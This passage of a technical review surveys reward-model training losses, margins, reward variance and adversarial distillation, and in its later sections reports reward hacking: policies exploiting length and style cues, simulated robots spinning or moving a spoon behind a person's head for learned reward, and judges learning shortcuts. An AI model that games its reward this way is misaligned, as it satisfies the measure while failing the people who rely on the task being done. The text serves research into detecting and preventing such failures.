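*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) argues that a margin has to separate good responses from bad ones without overly penalising subtle differences. It sets margins from the reward model's confidence to avoid the cost of human ratings.

*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also sets margins automatically. It is meant to set the largest margins where two responses have similar meanings and the reward model scores them almost equally, whereas Llama 2 set the largest margins where people saw the clearest difference.

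For each training batch, Li and colleagues calculate a cost for every combination of a preferred response i and a dispreferred response j:

cost = ½ × similarity of i and j + ½ × (1 − probability that the model prefers i to j)

An *optimal transport* algorithm then matches the preferred responses in the batch to the dispreferred ones at the lowest total cost, and can split a response between several matches. A pair's margin is the sum of the costs of its preferred response's matches, each weighted by the share of the total that the algorithm assigns to that match. Because a response can be matched with one from another prompt, a pair's margin depends partly on the rest of the batch.

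Under the published formula, none of these margins can exceed 1/B in a batch of B pairs, because each preferred response has a share of 1/B and no cost exceeds 1. For a batch of 64, that limit is 0.016, and a margin that small would barely change the loss unless the code rescales it. A simpler version, PointMargin, adds up the costs without matching, which would make its margins thousands of times larger for the same batch. Both versions learned faster than the baselines and ended up more accurate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the size of the margin.

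Much of APLOT's reported lead may come from comparison with a weak baseline. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, Li and colleagues report 74.1% on RewardBench, against 64.5% for the plain loss and 66.1% for a constant margin of 1. They took the baseline figures from an earlier paper. Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate of the plain loss extensively and reached 72.3% with the same Gemma model and twice as many pairs from the same collection.

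A larger model gives a closer comparison. A reward model trained with APLOT from Llama-3.1-8B on the curated Skywork dataset scored 92.1% on RewardBench. The Skywork team's own reward model, trained from the same base with the plain loss, scored 92.5%. On RM-Bench, a harder test, the APLOT model scored 71.7% against 70.1%. Li and colleagues also trained the Skywork model further with APLOT, which raised its RewardBench score to 94.4%, though extra training with the plain loss might have helped too.

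The evidence for margin terms is stronger when some labels are wrong. After Li and colleagues added 20% label noise to 20,000 pairs, average accuracy on three other tests was 72.4% with the plain loss, 74.0% with a constant margin and 76.2% with APLOT.

They also tested how well the scores hold up under optimisation, using best-of-N selection with up to 405 answers for each of 300 prompts. A larger "gold" reward model judged the chosen answers. With several of the other losses, quality levelled off or fell beyond about 19 answers, but with APLOT it kept rising. The gold model comes from the Skywork team, whose data also trained the reward models under test, so it may share some of their mistakes.

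Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. Its average score on nine benchmarks was 55.7 before training, 56.9 with the Skywork reward model and 58.6 with APLOT's. APLOT's policy scored 6 points higher than Skywork's on a programming test but 3 points lower on trivia. These results are better evidence than an accuracy score, although the two reward models may differ in more than their loss functions.

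A margin that grows when scores are close is based on the assumption that they should be further apart. The same assumption may explain why Patel and colleagues' method moved the reward further from the true reward when there were no labels to check it against.

### Adding more of the difficult pairs

In *MARS*, Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026) focus on the same pairs by changing the data instead of the loss. They find pairs that the current reward model scores almost equally, add new variants of them to the training set, and repeat this as the model improves.

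Their argument uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes. High curvature means that a pair narrows down the model's parameters more precisely. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the curvature is

probability of the right answer × probability of the wrong answer

The curvature is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. Adding pairs with small gaps therefore raises the average curvature, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove. But the calculation doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, so adding variants of a mislabelled pair would reinforce the mistake.

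MARS modestly improved trained policies. The team trained a small reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and used it to train two chatbots with about a billion parameters each. Their answers won 52% to 58% of comparisons with those of chatbots trained using either West-of-N, an earlier augmentation method, or a method that added variants of all pairs equally.

### Losses that stop pushing

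Some losses set a target gap, m, between the scores of the preferred and dispreferred behaviour. The *hinge loss*, max(0, m − gap), pushes the scores apart with constant strength until the gap reaches m, then stops. A squared loss, (gap − m)², also pulls the scores back together if the gap exceeds m, so it steers every pair towards the same gap.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares eight losses using the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and the same 80,000 preference pairs. The plain Bradley-Terry loss did best on RewardBench, with 93.8%. Focal loss, which gives extra weight to pairs the model finds difficult, scored 93.6%, the hinge loss 93.3% and the squared loss 92.3%. The worst result, 87.6%, came from a loss that pushes the score of every preferred response above zero and that of every dispreferred response below it. That loss requires a common zero point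 for all prompts, which pairwise comparisons cannot supply.

Most of these differences are too small to settle the question. When Liu and colleagues removed pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench and retrained with the plain loss, the score rose by 0.5 points, which equals the difference between the plain and hinge losses. They did not train a policy with any of the eight.

*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) trained small policies directly on preferences and found that hinge losses did slightly better than the usual ones. Replacing DPO's usual loss with a hinge raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.2 points, or 1.35 points after correcting for length. A similar change to APO, a related method, raised the two win rates by 2.0 and 1.39 points.

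The table shows the RewardBench results for the plain loss and its simplest alternatives. The margin column includes Liu and colleagues' hinge loss and Li and colleagues' constant margin of 1. The other rows use margins that vary between pairs.

| Reward model | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 70B | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, 70B, first trained to predict ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
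| Liu and colleagues, 27B | 93.8 | 93.3 | |
| Xie and colleagues, 3B | 75.2 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| Xie and colleagues, 2B | 72.3 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Li and colleagues, 2B | 64.5 | 66.1 | |

The margin helped in two cases, hurt in three and made no difference in one. Scaling did better than the plain loss in three of four cases, but the gains were clear only on Wang and colleagues' carefully filtered strength labels.

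### Holding the scores together

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that excessive spread is the problem. They start from the reward model's final layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. Training can widen the gap between two scores only by enlarging the weights or by moving the two hidden states further apart along the direction of the weights.

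Hong and colleagues find that training with the Bradley-Terry loss makes the lengths of the hidden states vary too much. They identify this as the main source of *over-optimisation*, by which they mean that accuracy keeps rising on data like the training set while it falls on unfamiliar data. They test this with familiar and new prompts, each combined with responses from familiar and new language models.

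Their remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation* (BSR), adds a penalty that pulls the sum of all scores in a training batch towards zero. This discourages an extreme score with nothing to offset it, but it limits the gaps between scores only indirectly, because scores of 50 and −50 also sum to zero. Fan and colleagues' centring term is stricter because it also limits the gaps.

BSR improved the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter reward models on difficult preference tasks by more than 5%. Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy trained with BSR's reward gave 40% shorter answers and had a 7% higher win rate. This is some of the best evidence for restraint because it comes from trained policies and longer answers cannot explain the higher win rate.

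Xie and colleagues tested margins and BSR under the same conditions, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Unified-Feedback. The plain loss scored 72.3% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for BSR and 71.2% for the margin, so neither addition improved accuracy. They also tried *layer normalisation*, which gives hidden states a standard scale before the final layer. This should have helped if variation in the lengths of hidden states were the main problem on this benchmark, but the average score did not change. However, Hong and colleagues' strongest results concern unfamiliar data and trained policies, which RewardBench may not reflect.

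In the best-of-N test, APLOT's rewards withstood heavy selection better than rewards trained with the other losses, which suggests that a margin need not cause over-optimisation. But if APLOT's margins are as small as the published formula implies, the test provides little evidence about margins as large as 1 or 3.

### Learning more from pairs that look different

Xie and colleagues identify another problem with the Bradley-Terry loss, which neither margins nor BSR directly correct. A pair's effect on the final layer depends on more than how badly the model misjudges it:

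size of update = weight × distance between the two hidden states

They derived a similar expression as an upper limit for the rest of the network, assuming the network responds smoothly to changes in its parameters. They checked it by grouping pairs with nearly the same gap. Within each group, pairs with more distant hidden states produced larger updates.

Suppose a model correctly ranks a polite refusal above a set of dangerous instructions, with a gap of 2. The two texts have little in common, so their hidden states might be 10 units apart, and the update is 0.12 × 10 = 1.2. The model also wrongly ranks a faulty program above a nearly identical correct one, with a gap of −2. If their hidden states are 1 unit apart, the update is 0.88 × 1 = 0.88, which is smaller than the update from the pair the model already ranks correctly.

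A constant margin of 1 makes this imbalance worse by raising the updates to 2.7 and 0.95. Margins based on strength of preference could make it worse still if people's strongest preferences tend to be between responses that look very different. APLOT counteracts the imbalance by giving similar responses larger margins, but a margin can raise a pair's weight to at most 1, which may not make up for a tenfold difference in distance.

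In RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and produced the smallest updates. Many of them differ by a single error. Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states, after comparing that distance with a running average:

loss = (average distance / this pair's distance) × log(1 + exp(−gap))

NormBT raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 to 1.7 points over the plain loss across four combinations of base model and dataset. The gains on reasoning were larger, from 3.3 to 7.6 points. NormBT also did better on average on three other benchmarks. But it is sensitive to how it measures distance, and without the running average it scored 67.8% with the smaller model, well below the plain loss.

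Adding NormBT to the margin loss raised accuracy from 71.2% to 72.3%, but NormBT without a margin reached 73.6%. The margin lowered accuracy even with NormBT's correction for distance, so the distance problem cannot be the only reason margins did badly on this dataset.

Small distances may also be misleading in some data. Two responses can have close hidden states because one contains a decisive error that the model fails to detect, or because they are equally good and the annotator chose almost at random. NormBT gives both kinds of pair more weight. Xie and colleagues argue that close pairs in well-curated data often reflect meaningful distinctions, but noisier data could contain many pairs labelled almost at random.

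They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, but they tested best-of-N selection with up to 402 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. A larger gold reward model gave higher scores to the answers selected with NormBT than to those selected with the plain, margin, scaled and label-smoothing losses. The gold model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, and the smaller models' training pairs came from the same dataset, so the test could miss any fault in that dataset.

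## Does a reward that separates more make the policy learn faster?

Most experiments on margins tested whether a reward model ranks a fixed set of pairs correctly. Razin and colleagues instead studied how quickly a policy improves when trained on the reward. They prove that learning is slow when reward variance is low, meaning that the reward gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. High variance removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee that the policy learns quickly or learns the right thing.

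### Why similar scores slow learning down

Policy gradient raises the average score by moving probability from some responses to others. If all the likely responses score about the same, moving probability between them barely changes the average. The training objective is then almost flat, so its gradient is small and the policy learns slowly.

The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number for each response. Training changes each number at a rate of

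probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

In the invented example with answers A to D, the policy gives A a probability of 0.25. A scores 0.1 above the policy's average under Reward 1 and 0.6 above it under Reward 2, so the rates are 0.025 and 0.15. Without a KL penalty, training on Reward 1 follows the same path as training on Reward 2 but takes six times as long. Reward 1's very low score for D has no effect, because the policy never produces D.

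A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that learning will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives of the objective small. They obtain a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount:

time ≥ constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

The reward variance is measured under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. Cutting it to one-eighth doubles the minimum training time. This limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned one, with or without a KL penalty. For the simple policies above, the proof gives an exponent of −1/2, which matches the example, where training takes six times as long when the variance is 1/36 as large.

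The constant shrinks with the square of the maximum response length, so for ordinary chatbot answers the limit is far too low to predict how long training will take. It is also only a lower limit, so a reward with high variance can still be slow to learn from.

### How a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward can rank every response correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that such a reward can make learning arbitrarily slow, while a reward that ranks almost everything incorrectly can make learning fast.

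The fast but inaccurate reward puts one good response far above the rest and ranks all the others in reverse order. With 100 possible responses, it would be right on only 2% of pairs. The policy still improves quickly if it already produces the good response reasonably often, because the reward favours only that response. This example is extreme, but by the general theorem, rewards that teach quickly and rewards that teach slowly both exist at almost any level of accuracy.

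The best reward also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward gives 1 to a single response and −1 to all others. If a policy produces this response a third of the time, the scores vary widely. But they barely vary for a policy that almost never produces it, because nearly every sample scores −1.

None of this affects best-of-N selection, where a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal. The best-of-N tests in the research on margins therefore can't show how well those rewards would train a policy. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N selection, but two soon made the policy worse when used with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm.

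### Testing the theory on language models

Razin and colleagues used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The models differed in how many training prompts had on-policy pairs, which were sampled from the starting policy. The other prompts kept responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models.

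A sixth reward was perfectly accurate but had low variance. It was the true reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which preserves every ranking but leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from on those prompts. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
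|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

To put the rewards on one scale, they divided each reward's scores by their standard deviation across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of all variation that lies between responses to the same prompt. For the true reward, that share is about a quarter, and the rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others. The policy learns nothing from differences between prompts, because the training algorithm, RLOO, only compares responses to the same prompt.

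After one pass through the training schedule, reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.283 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.940. True reward rose much more slowly when the policy trained on the compressed reward than when it trained on the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

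These correlations are based on only six rewards, and the negative one for accuracy is largely due to the compressed reward. Among the five trained models, higher variance on the policy's responses always comes with higher accuracy on them, so we can't tell from those five which one matters. The evidence that distinguishes their effects comes from the compressed reward, which is artificial, and from the early lead over the true reward.

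A repeat with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, weakens the case for variance alone. Variance still predicted how fast the learned reward rose (correlation 0.941), but its correlation with the gain in true reward was only 0.409. Combining variance with accuracy raised the latter correlation to 0.892. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) states that Razin and colleagues established that variance matters more than accuracy, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

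The advantage of high variance is also limited to early training. When training on a learned reward continued, the true reward levelled off sooner than when the policy was trained on the true reward directly, and it sometimes fell. With more accurate learned rewards, the policy usually reached a given true reward with less change, as measured by KL divergence.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The reward model that produced the best true reward varied from policy to policy. Of the four, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. But its accuracy on RewardBench was only 65.4%, and those gains did not bring a higher true reward.

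### Can variance be raised on purpose?

Multiplying every score by a constant greater than one raises the variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that it didn't change their results. Multiplication enlarges noise along with the useful differences. They also trained with Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels changes in the overall scale of the gradient.

In another test, the rewards were rescaled so that each had the same average variance at the start of training. The original variance still predicted how well the policy learned from each reward, so the raw size of the score differences can't explain the result. Accuracy on the policy's responses might, since in the trained models it rose along with variance.

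They suggest requiring larger margins when training the reward model, but don't test this. A margin acts on labelled pairs, and Reward 1 in the invented example shows that a wide gap between A and D can leave A, B and C almost tied. Training on on-policy pairs instead of UltraFeedback pairs is more promising. In their experiment, this doubled the variance from 0.314 to 0.630 and raised accuracy on the policy's responses, with no change to the loss.

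### When a lower score helps

Variance also doesn't measure which responses differ in reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives the best one. A response's probability changes at a rate proportional to that probability, so most of the increase can go to the mediocre answer.

Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 49% of the time and a bad answer 50% of the time, and their true scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. The policy's average score is 0.304. Training on the true reward initially pushes the mediocre answer up about 20 times as hard as the best one. The average score rises quickly, then stalls near 0.6 because the policy now gives the mediocre answer almost every time.

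A reward that wrongly scores the mediocre answer as 0 raises the probability of only the best answer. Progress is slower at first, but the policy doesn't get stuck on the mediocre answer. The accurate reward has a variance of 0.094 and the inaccurate one 0.010, so choosing the reward with the higher variance would mean choosing the one under which the policy stalls.

Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long and that errors on very unlikely responses have little effect. Their proofs assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a simple type of policy. In experiments with language models, they adjusted accuracy to give harmful mistakes more weight. The adjusted measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but some predictions were still poor. They also show that partial credit can hurt training if the policy produces partly correct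 answers much more often than fully correct ones.

### How separating the teacher can flatten the student's scores

A training loss can widen one reward gap while closing the gaps that the policy learns from. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu et al., 2026) found this in adversarial distillation, where a small *student* model learns to imitate a larger *teacher* from the teacher's text alone. A critic learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, and its scores are the student's reward.

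For each prompt, the student writes N answers. If the teacher's answer scores T and the student's answers score s₁ to s_N, the critic's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the N comparisons:

average of log(1 + exp(sᵢ − T))

The proof takes three steps:

1. Hold T and the student's average score fixed.
2. The function log(1 + exp(s − T)) curves upwards everywhere, so by Jensen's inequality its average over several scores is at least its value at the average score.
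3. The two are equal only if all N scores are the same. At any given average, the loss is therefore lowest when the critic doesn't distinguish between the student's answers at all.

For example, suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and four student answers score −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The loss is 0.196, whereas it would be 0.127 if all four student answers scored 0. Training pushes down hardest on the student score closest to the teacher's. It pushes the score of 1.5 down 13 times as hard as the score of −1.5, so the highest student scores fall towards the rest.

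The argument extends beyond distillation to the softmax loss in contrastive reward learning and to GAIL's discriminator, because both penalise high scores for negatives through functions that curve upwards.

Cui and colleagues note that collapse isn't inevitable, since the teacher's score and the student's average also change during training. And because a critic is a neural network, it can't set each score independently. If it learns to recognise the teacher's answers by their correctness, it will tend to score the student's correct answers above the incorrect ones.

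In practice the collapse was partial. Cui and colleagues examined GAD, an earlier adversarial distillation method, with Qwen2.5-3B as the student, GPT-5 as the teacher and eight answers per prompt. They divided the standard deviation of each group's scores by the standard deviation of all scores at the same training step. This ratio was below 0.15 in about 8.5% of groups and below 0.25 in about 15%, and neither share changed much during training.

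The student trains with GRPO, so when the scores in a group are nearly equal, small errors by the critic can determine which answers get the large advantages. If the closest two scores are 0.1 apart, errors of just over 0.05 in opposite directions can reverse their order.

### Restoring the spread

The remedy, groupwise reward geometry conditioning (GRGC), changes both the critic's loss and the calculation of advantages. The first change is a penalty on groups whose scores don't have a chosen spread:

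1. Sort the critic's N scores for the student's answers.
2. Compute N evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For four answers these are −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15.
3. Add the group's average score to each quantile to get the targets.
4. Match the lowest score to the lowest target, the next to the next, and so on. The penalty is the average squared difference.

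This is an *optimal transport* penalty because matching in sorted order minimises the total distance needed to move one set of numbers onto another. The penalty doesn't depend on the group's average, so the critic can still score all the student's answers far below the teacher's.

Take four scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. Their average is 1, so the targets are −0.15, 0.68, 1.32 and 2.15, and the penalty is 0.475. Cui and colleagues prove that the penalty is always at least

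(group's standard deviation − targets' standard deviation)²

The two standard deviations are 0.158 and 0.844, which gives a minimum penalty of 0.471. If all four scores were equal, the minimum would be 0.712, whatever their average.

The critic's total loss adds this penalty with a weight of only 0.01. The next table compares the weighted penalty with the pull towards collapse, using groups with an average of 0.

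| Student scores | Loss, teacher at 2 | Loss, teacher at 6 | Penalty × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.1960 | 0.0043 | 0.0008 |
| −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1282 | 0.0025 | 0.0048 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1269 | 0.0025 | 0.0071 |

With the teacher at 2, the narrow group has the lowest total, so the penalty prevents complete collapse but the scores stay close together. With the teacher at 6, the wide group has the lowest total. Once the critic identifies the teacher with high confidence, flattening the student's scores has almost no benefit, so a small penalty is enough to spread them out.

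The second change enlarges the differences that remain. GRGC standardises each group's scores, raises their absolute values to the power 1.5 while keeping their signs, and then computes the usual GRPO advantages. For the narrow group in the table, this widens the difference in advantage between the best two answers from 0.63 to 0.86 without changing the order.

### What the extra spread achieved

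With GRGC, the share of groups with a ratio below 0.15 fell from about 8.5% to under 2%. Each remaining group consisted of eight identical answers, which ought to score the same. Doubling the number of answers per group under GAD had a smaller effect, reducing the share from 8.0% to 6.8% in a test with a smaller student.

Cui and colleagues had a large language model score each student's answers against reference answers, with 50 meaning equal quality. On held-out prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.4 with GAD and 50.2 with GRGC. Its answers beat the reference 25.1% of the time with GAD and 45.3% with GRGC. Human judges also preferred GRGC's answers.

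Tests without a judge also showed gains. On IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model followed instructions, the same student's strict accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.0%. On 500 mathematics problems, a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 46.4% before distillation, 44.0% after GAD and 49.6% after GRGC.

The benefit of the spread penalty by itself is less clear. The table gives the judge's scores for the 3-billion-parameter student after one and two passes of adversarial training.

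| | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| GAD | 48.44 | 48.52 |
| Spread penalty only | 47.52 | 49.60 |
| Power transform only | 48.88 | 48.95 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 |

The student trained with the penalty alone was worse than GAD's after one pass and better after two. This seems to conflict with a simple rule that more spread means faster learning, at least early in training. Cui and colleagues suggest that the penalty first organises the scores without immediately making the best answers stand out.

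The shape of the spread also seemed to matter. For the smaller student, the full method scored 47.36 with normal quantiles and 46.83 with a penalty that controlled only the variance. Quantiles from two distributions with heavier tails gave 46.52 and 46.54, barely above the 46.44 from the power transform alone. These differences are small. Cui and colleagues repeated the judging five times on the same answers, which measures the judge's inconsistency but not how much results vary between training runs.

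### Does a forced spread invent differences?

GRGC's penalty sets the same target spread for every group. For eight answers, the target standard deviation is about 0.92, whether the answers range from excellent to useless or are all equally good. The penalty contains no information about quality, so the ranking of the answers has to come from the critic.

Suppose the student answers a simple factual question correctly eight times, in slightly different words. An accurate reward would score all eight the same, but equal scores incur a high penalty. The critic can lower the penalty by scoring the answers on something that does vary, such as length or tone.

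The training records suggest that the critic sometimes gave different scores to equally good answers. Excluding groups of identical answers, the lowest ratio in GRGC's 192,000 groups was 0.81, so the critic never gave eight different answers nearly the same score. Yet some of those groups very probably contained answers of equal quality.

GRPO would have enlarged any tiny difference in those groups even without the penalty, so the penalty isn't the only cause. But the penalty may make the errors systematic instead of random. Random noise varies from prompt to prompt and partly averages out, whereas a critic that consistently uses length to separate equal answers would push the student in the same direction every time.

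The GRGC student's answers did not grow longer than the teacher's. On LMSYS-Chat, they averaged 328 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), compared with 329 for the teacher's and 438 for the GAD student's. Together with the results on instructions and mathematics, this suggests that the extra spread in rewards helped more than any invented differences hurt. These results don't rule out subtler bad habits, which would show up most clearly on prompts where all of the student's answers are equally good.

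Automatic checkers avoid this problem in mathematics because they give every correct answer the same reward. A critic trained to spread out the rewards within every group can't do that unless the answers are identical.

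## When does pushing for separation cause reward hacking?

A separation penalty shrinks when the gap in reward between preferred and dispreferred behaviour widens for any reason. If the preferred answers in a dataset are both better and longer, a reward function can widen the gap by scoring quality, length or both. Reward hacking becomes possible when the reward function favours something that the policy can increase without improving its answers.

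### The widest gap can come from the wrong feature

Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is 1 unit higher in quality and 2 units longer. The reward is a weighted sum of quality and length, and the squares of the two weights must sum to 1 to fix its scale. The last column of the table shows how the reward changes when a policy makes an answer 3 units longer and 1 unit worse.

| | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Gap on every pair | Score change from padding |
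|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Length alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | +3 |
| Widest gap | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 | +2.24 |

All three rewards rank every pair correctly. A penalty based on a required gap of 2 rules out the true reward but allows a reward based only on length. Under the widest-gap reward, padding raises the score by 2.24 while quality falls by 1.

The plain Bradley-Terry loss would choose the same widest-gap weights, because it also falls as the gap grows. These data can't show what a margin adds. For that, some pairs have to contradict the length rule, so let the preferred answer in one pair out of ten be better by 1 but shorter by 2. With the same limit on the weights, the lowest average loss comes from these rewards:

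| Margin | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Score change from padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.55 | +0.83 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.68 | +1.30 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.78 | +1.71 |

A reward based on quality alone would rank every pair correctly, but all three of these rewards misrank the contradicting pairs, and a larger margin shifts more weight to length. A constant margin reduces the relative influence of hard pairs. Without a margin, each contradicting pair affects the weights 4.5 times as strongly as an ordinary pair, but with a margin of 2, it affects them only 2.1 times as strongly.

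This result depends on the limit on the weights. Without it, training would eventually settle on quality, the only one of the two features that fits every pair. But a real reward model has thousands of other features, which it can use to memorise the exceptions.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show this happening in classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature always matched the correct label. A *shortcut* feature was ten times as large but matched the label only 90% of the time. The other 298 features were noise. The classifier got every training example right, but scored below 40% on new examples in which the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong label. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the rest using the noise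 features.

That solution needs smaller weights than relying on the correct feature does. If a model can fit every example, training on this kind of loss tends towards the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights that give each example a gap of at least 1. Puli and colleagues prove that this solution depends more on the shortcut than on the correct feature if the shortcut is reliable and large enough. Their loss has no margin term and takes the same form as the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which therefore already contains the pressure that causes the problem.

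Asking for the *same* gap on every example has the opposite effect. The shortcut widens the gap on some examples and narrows it on others, so a classifier with equal gaps can't use it. Puli and colleagues prove this when there are fewer features than examples, and propose losses that rise again once the gap passes a target. The squared loss that Liu and colleagues tried on reward models has this shape. Such losses suit preference data less well, because some answers are much better than the alternative and others only slightly, so even the true reward has unequal gaps.

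### Length and style in current reward models

Recent reward models do rely on cues such as style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents each answer in three styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. The model picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

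A mild imbalance in the training data is enough to cause this. *Patterning in Practice* cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models learned a strong link between length and score from this imbalance.

Policies then exploit the cues. In the counselling and creative-writing experiments of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most of the policy's responses, and even to its written reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

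A judge can also learn the wrong cue with no sign of a problem in its training reward. *RightDiff* (2026) describes judges that compare two responses, list the differences that matter and pick a winner. One version earned reward only for picking the right winner. Over 200 training steps, it reached about the same outcome reward as the full method, but the reasons it gave moved steadily away from the reference reasons. Its shortcuts worked on simple benchmarks but failed on harder ones.

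None of these experiments needed a margin to produce the problem. They fit a more general account in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). According to the survey, strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features dominate the scores of those outputs. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found a sign of this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Hacked responses lay far from the starting policy's ordinary responses in their reward model's internal representations.

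### Accurate rewards that train failing policies

The most systematic early study of the problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), used simulated robots. For each of three tasks, it trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
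|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training can't explain the failures, because the failing policies scored higher than the successful ones under the learned rewards. In the reaching task, the failing policy's learned reward was 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

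In that task the arm folded up and spun. The training data contained a slight correlation between joint speed and reward, so the learned reward put a small positive weight on speed. Spinning produced speeds far outside the training data, so even this small weight gave a large reward. In the feeding task, most of the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward favoured a lower *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

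Tien and colleagues then changed one factor at a time. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the reaching policy, but it didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. Adding realistic noise to the preferences made policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another that had 98.5% accuracy and was trained on less data.

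Hiding relevant information from the reward model hurt performance the most. When the reward model couldn't observe the food on the spoon, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. Adding a KL penalty to keep the policy near the training data made performance worse, because the policy exploited the penalty as well.

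These rewards were also trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The study shows that a reward can separate behaviour well on a test set and still be severely hacked, but it doesn't show whether pushing for more separation would have made the hacking worse.

### Discriminators that recognise irrelevant objects

Adversarial imitation is a purer case because the discriminator is trained only to separate the expert from the policy. Early in training, it can do this because the policy performs the task badly. As the policy improves, that difference disappears, and the discriminator must use whatever differences remain.

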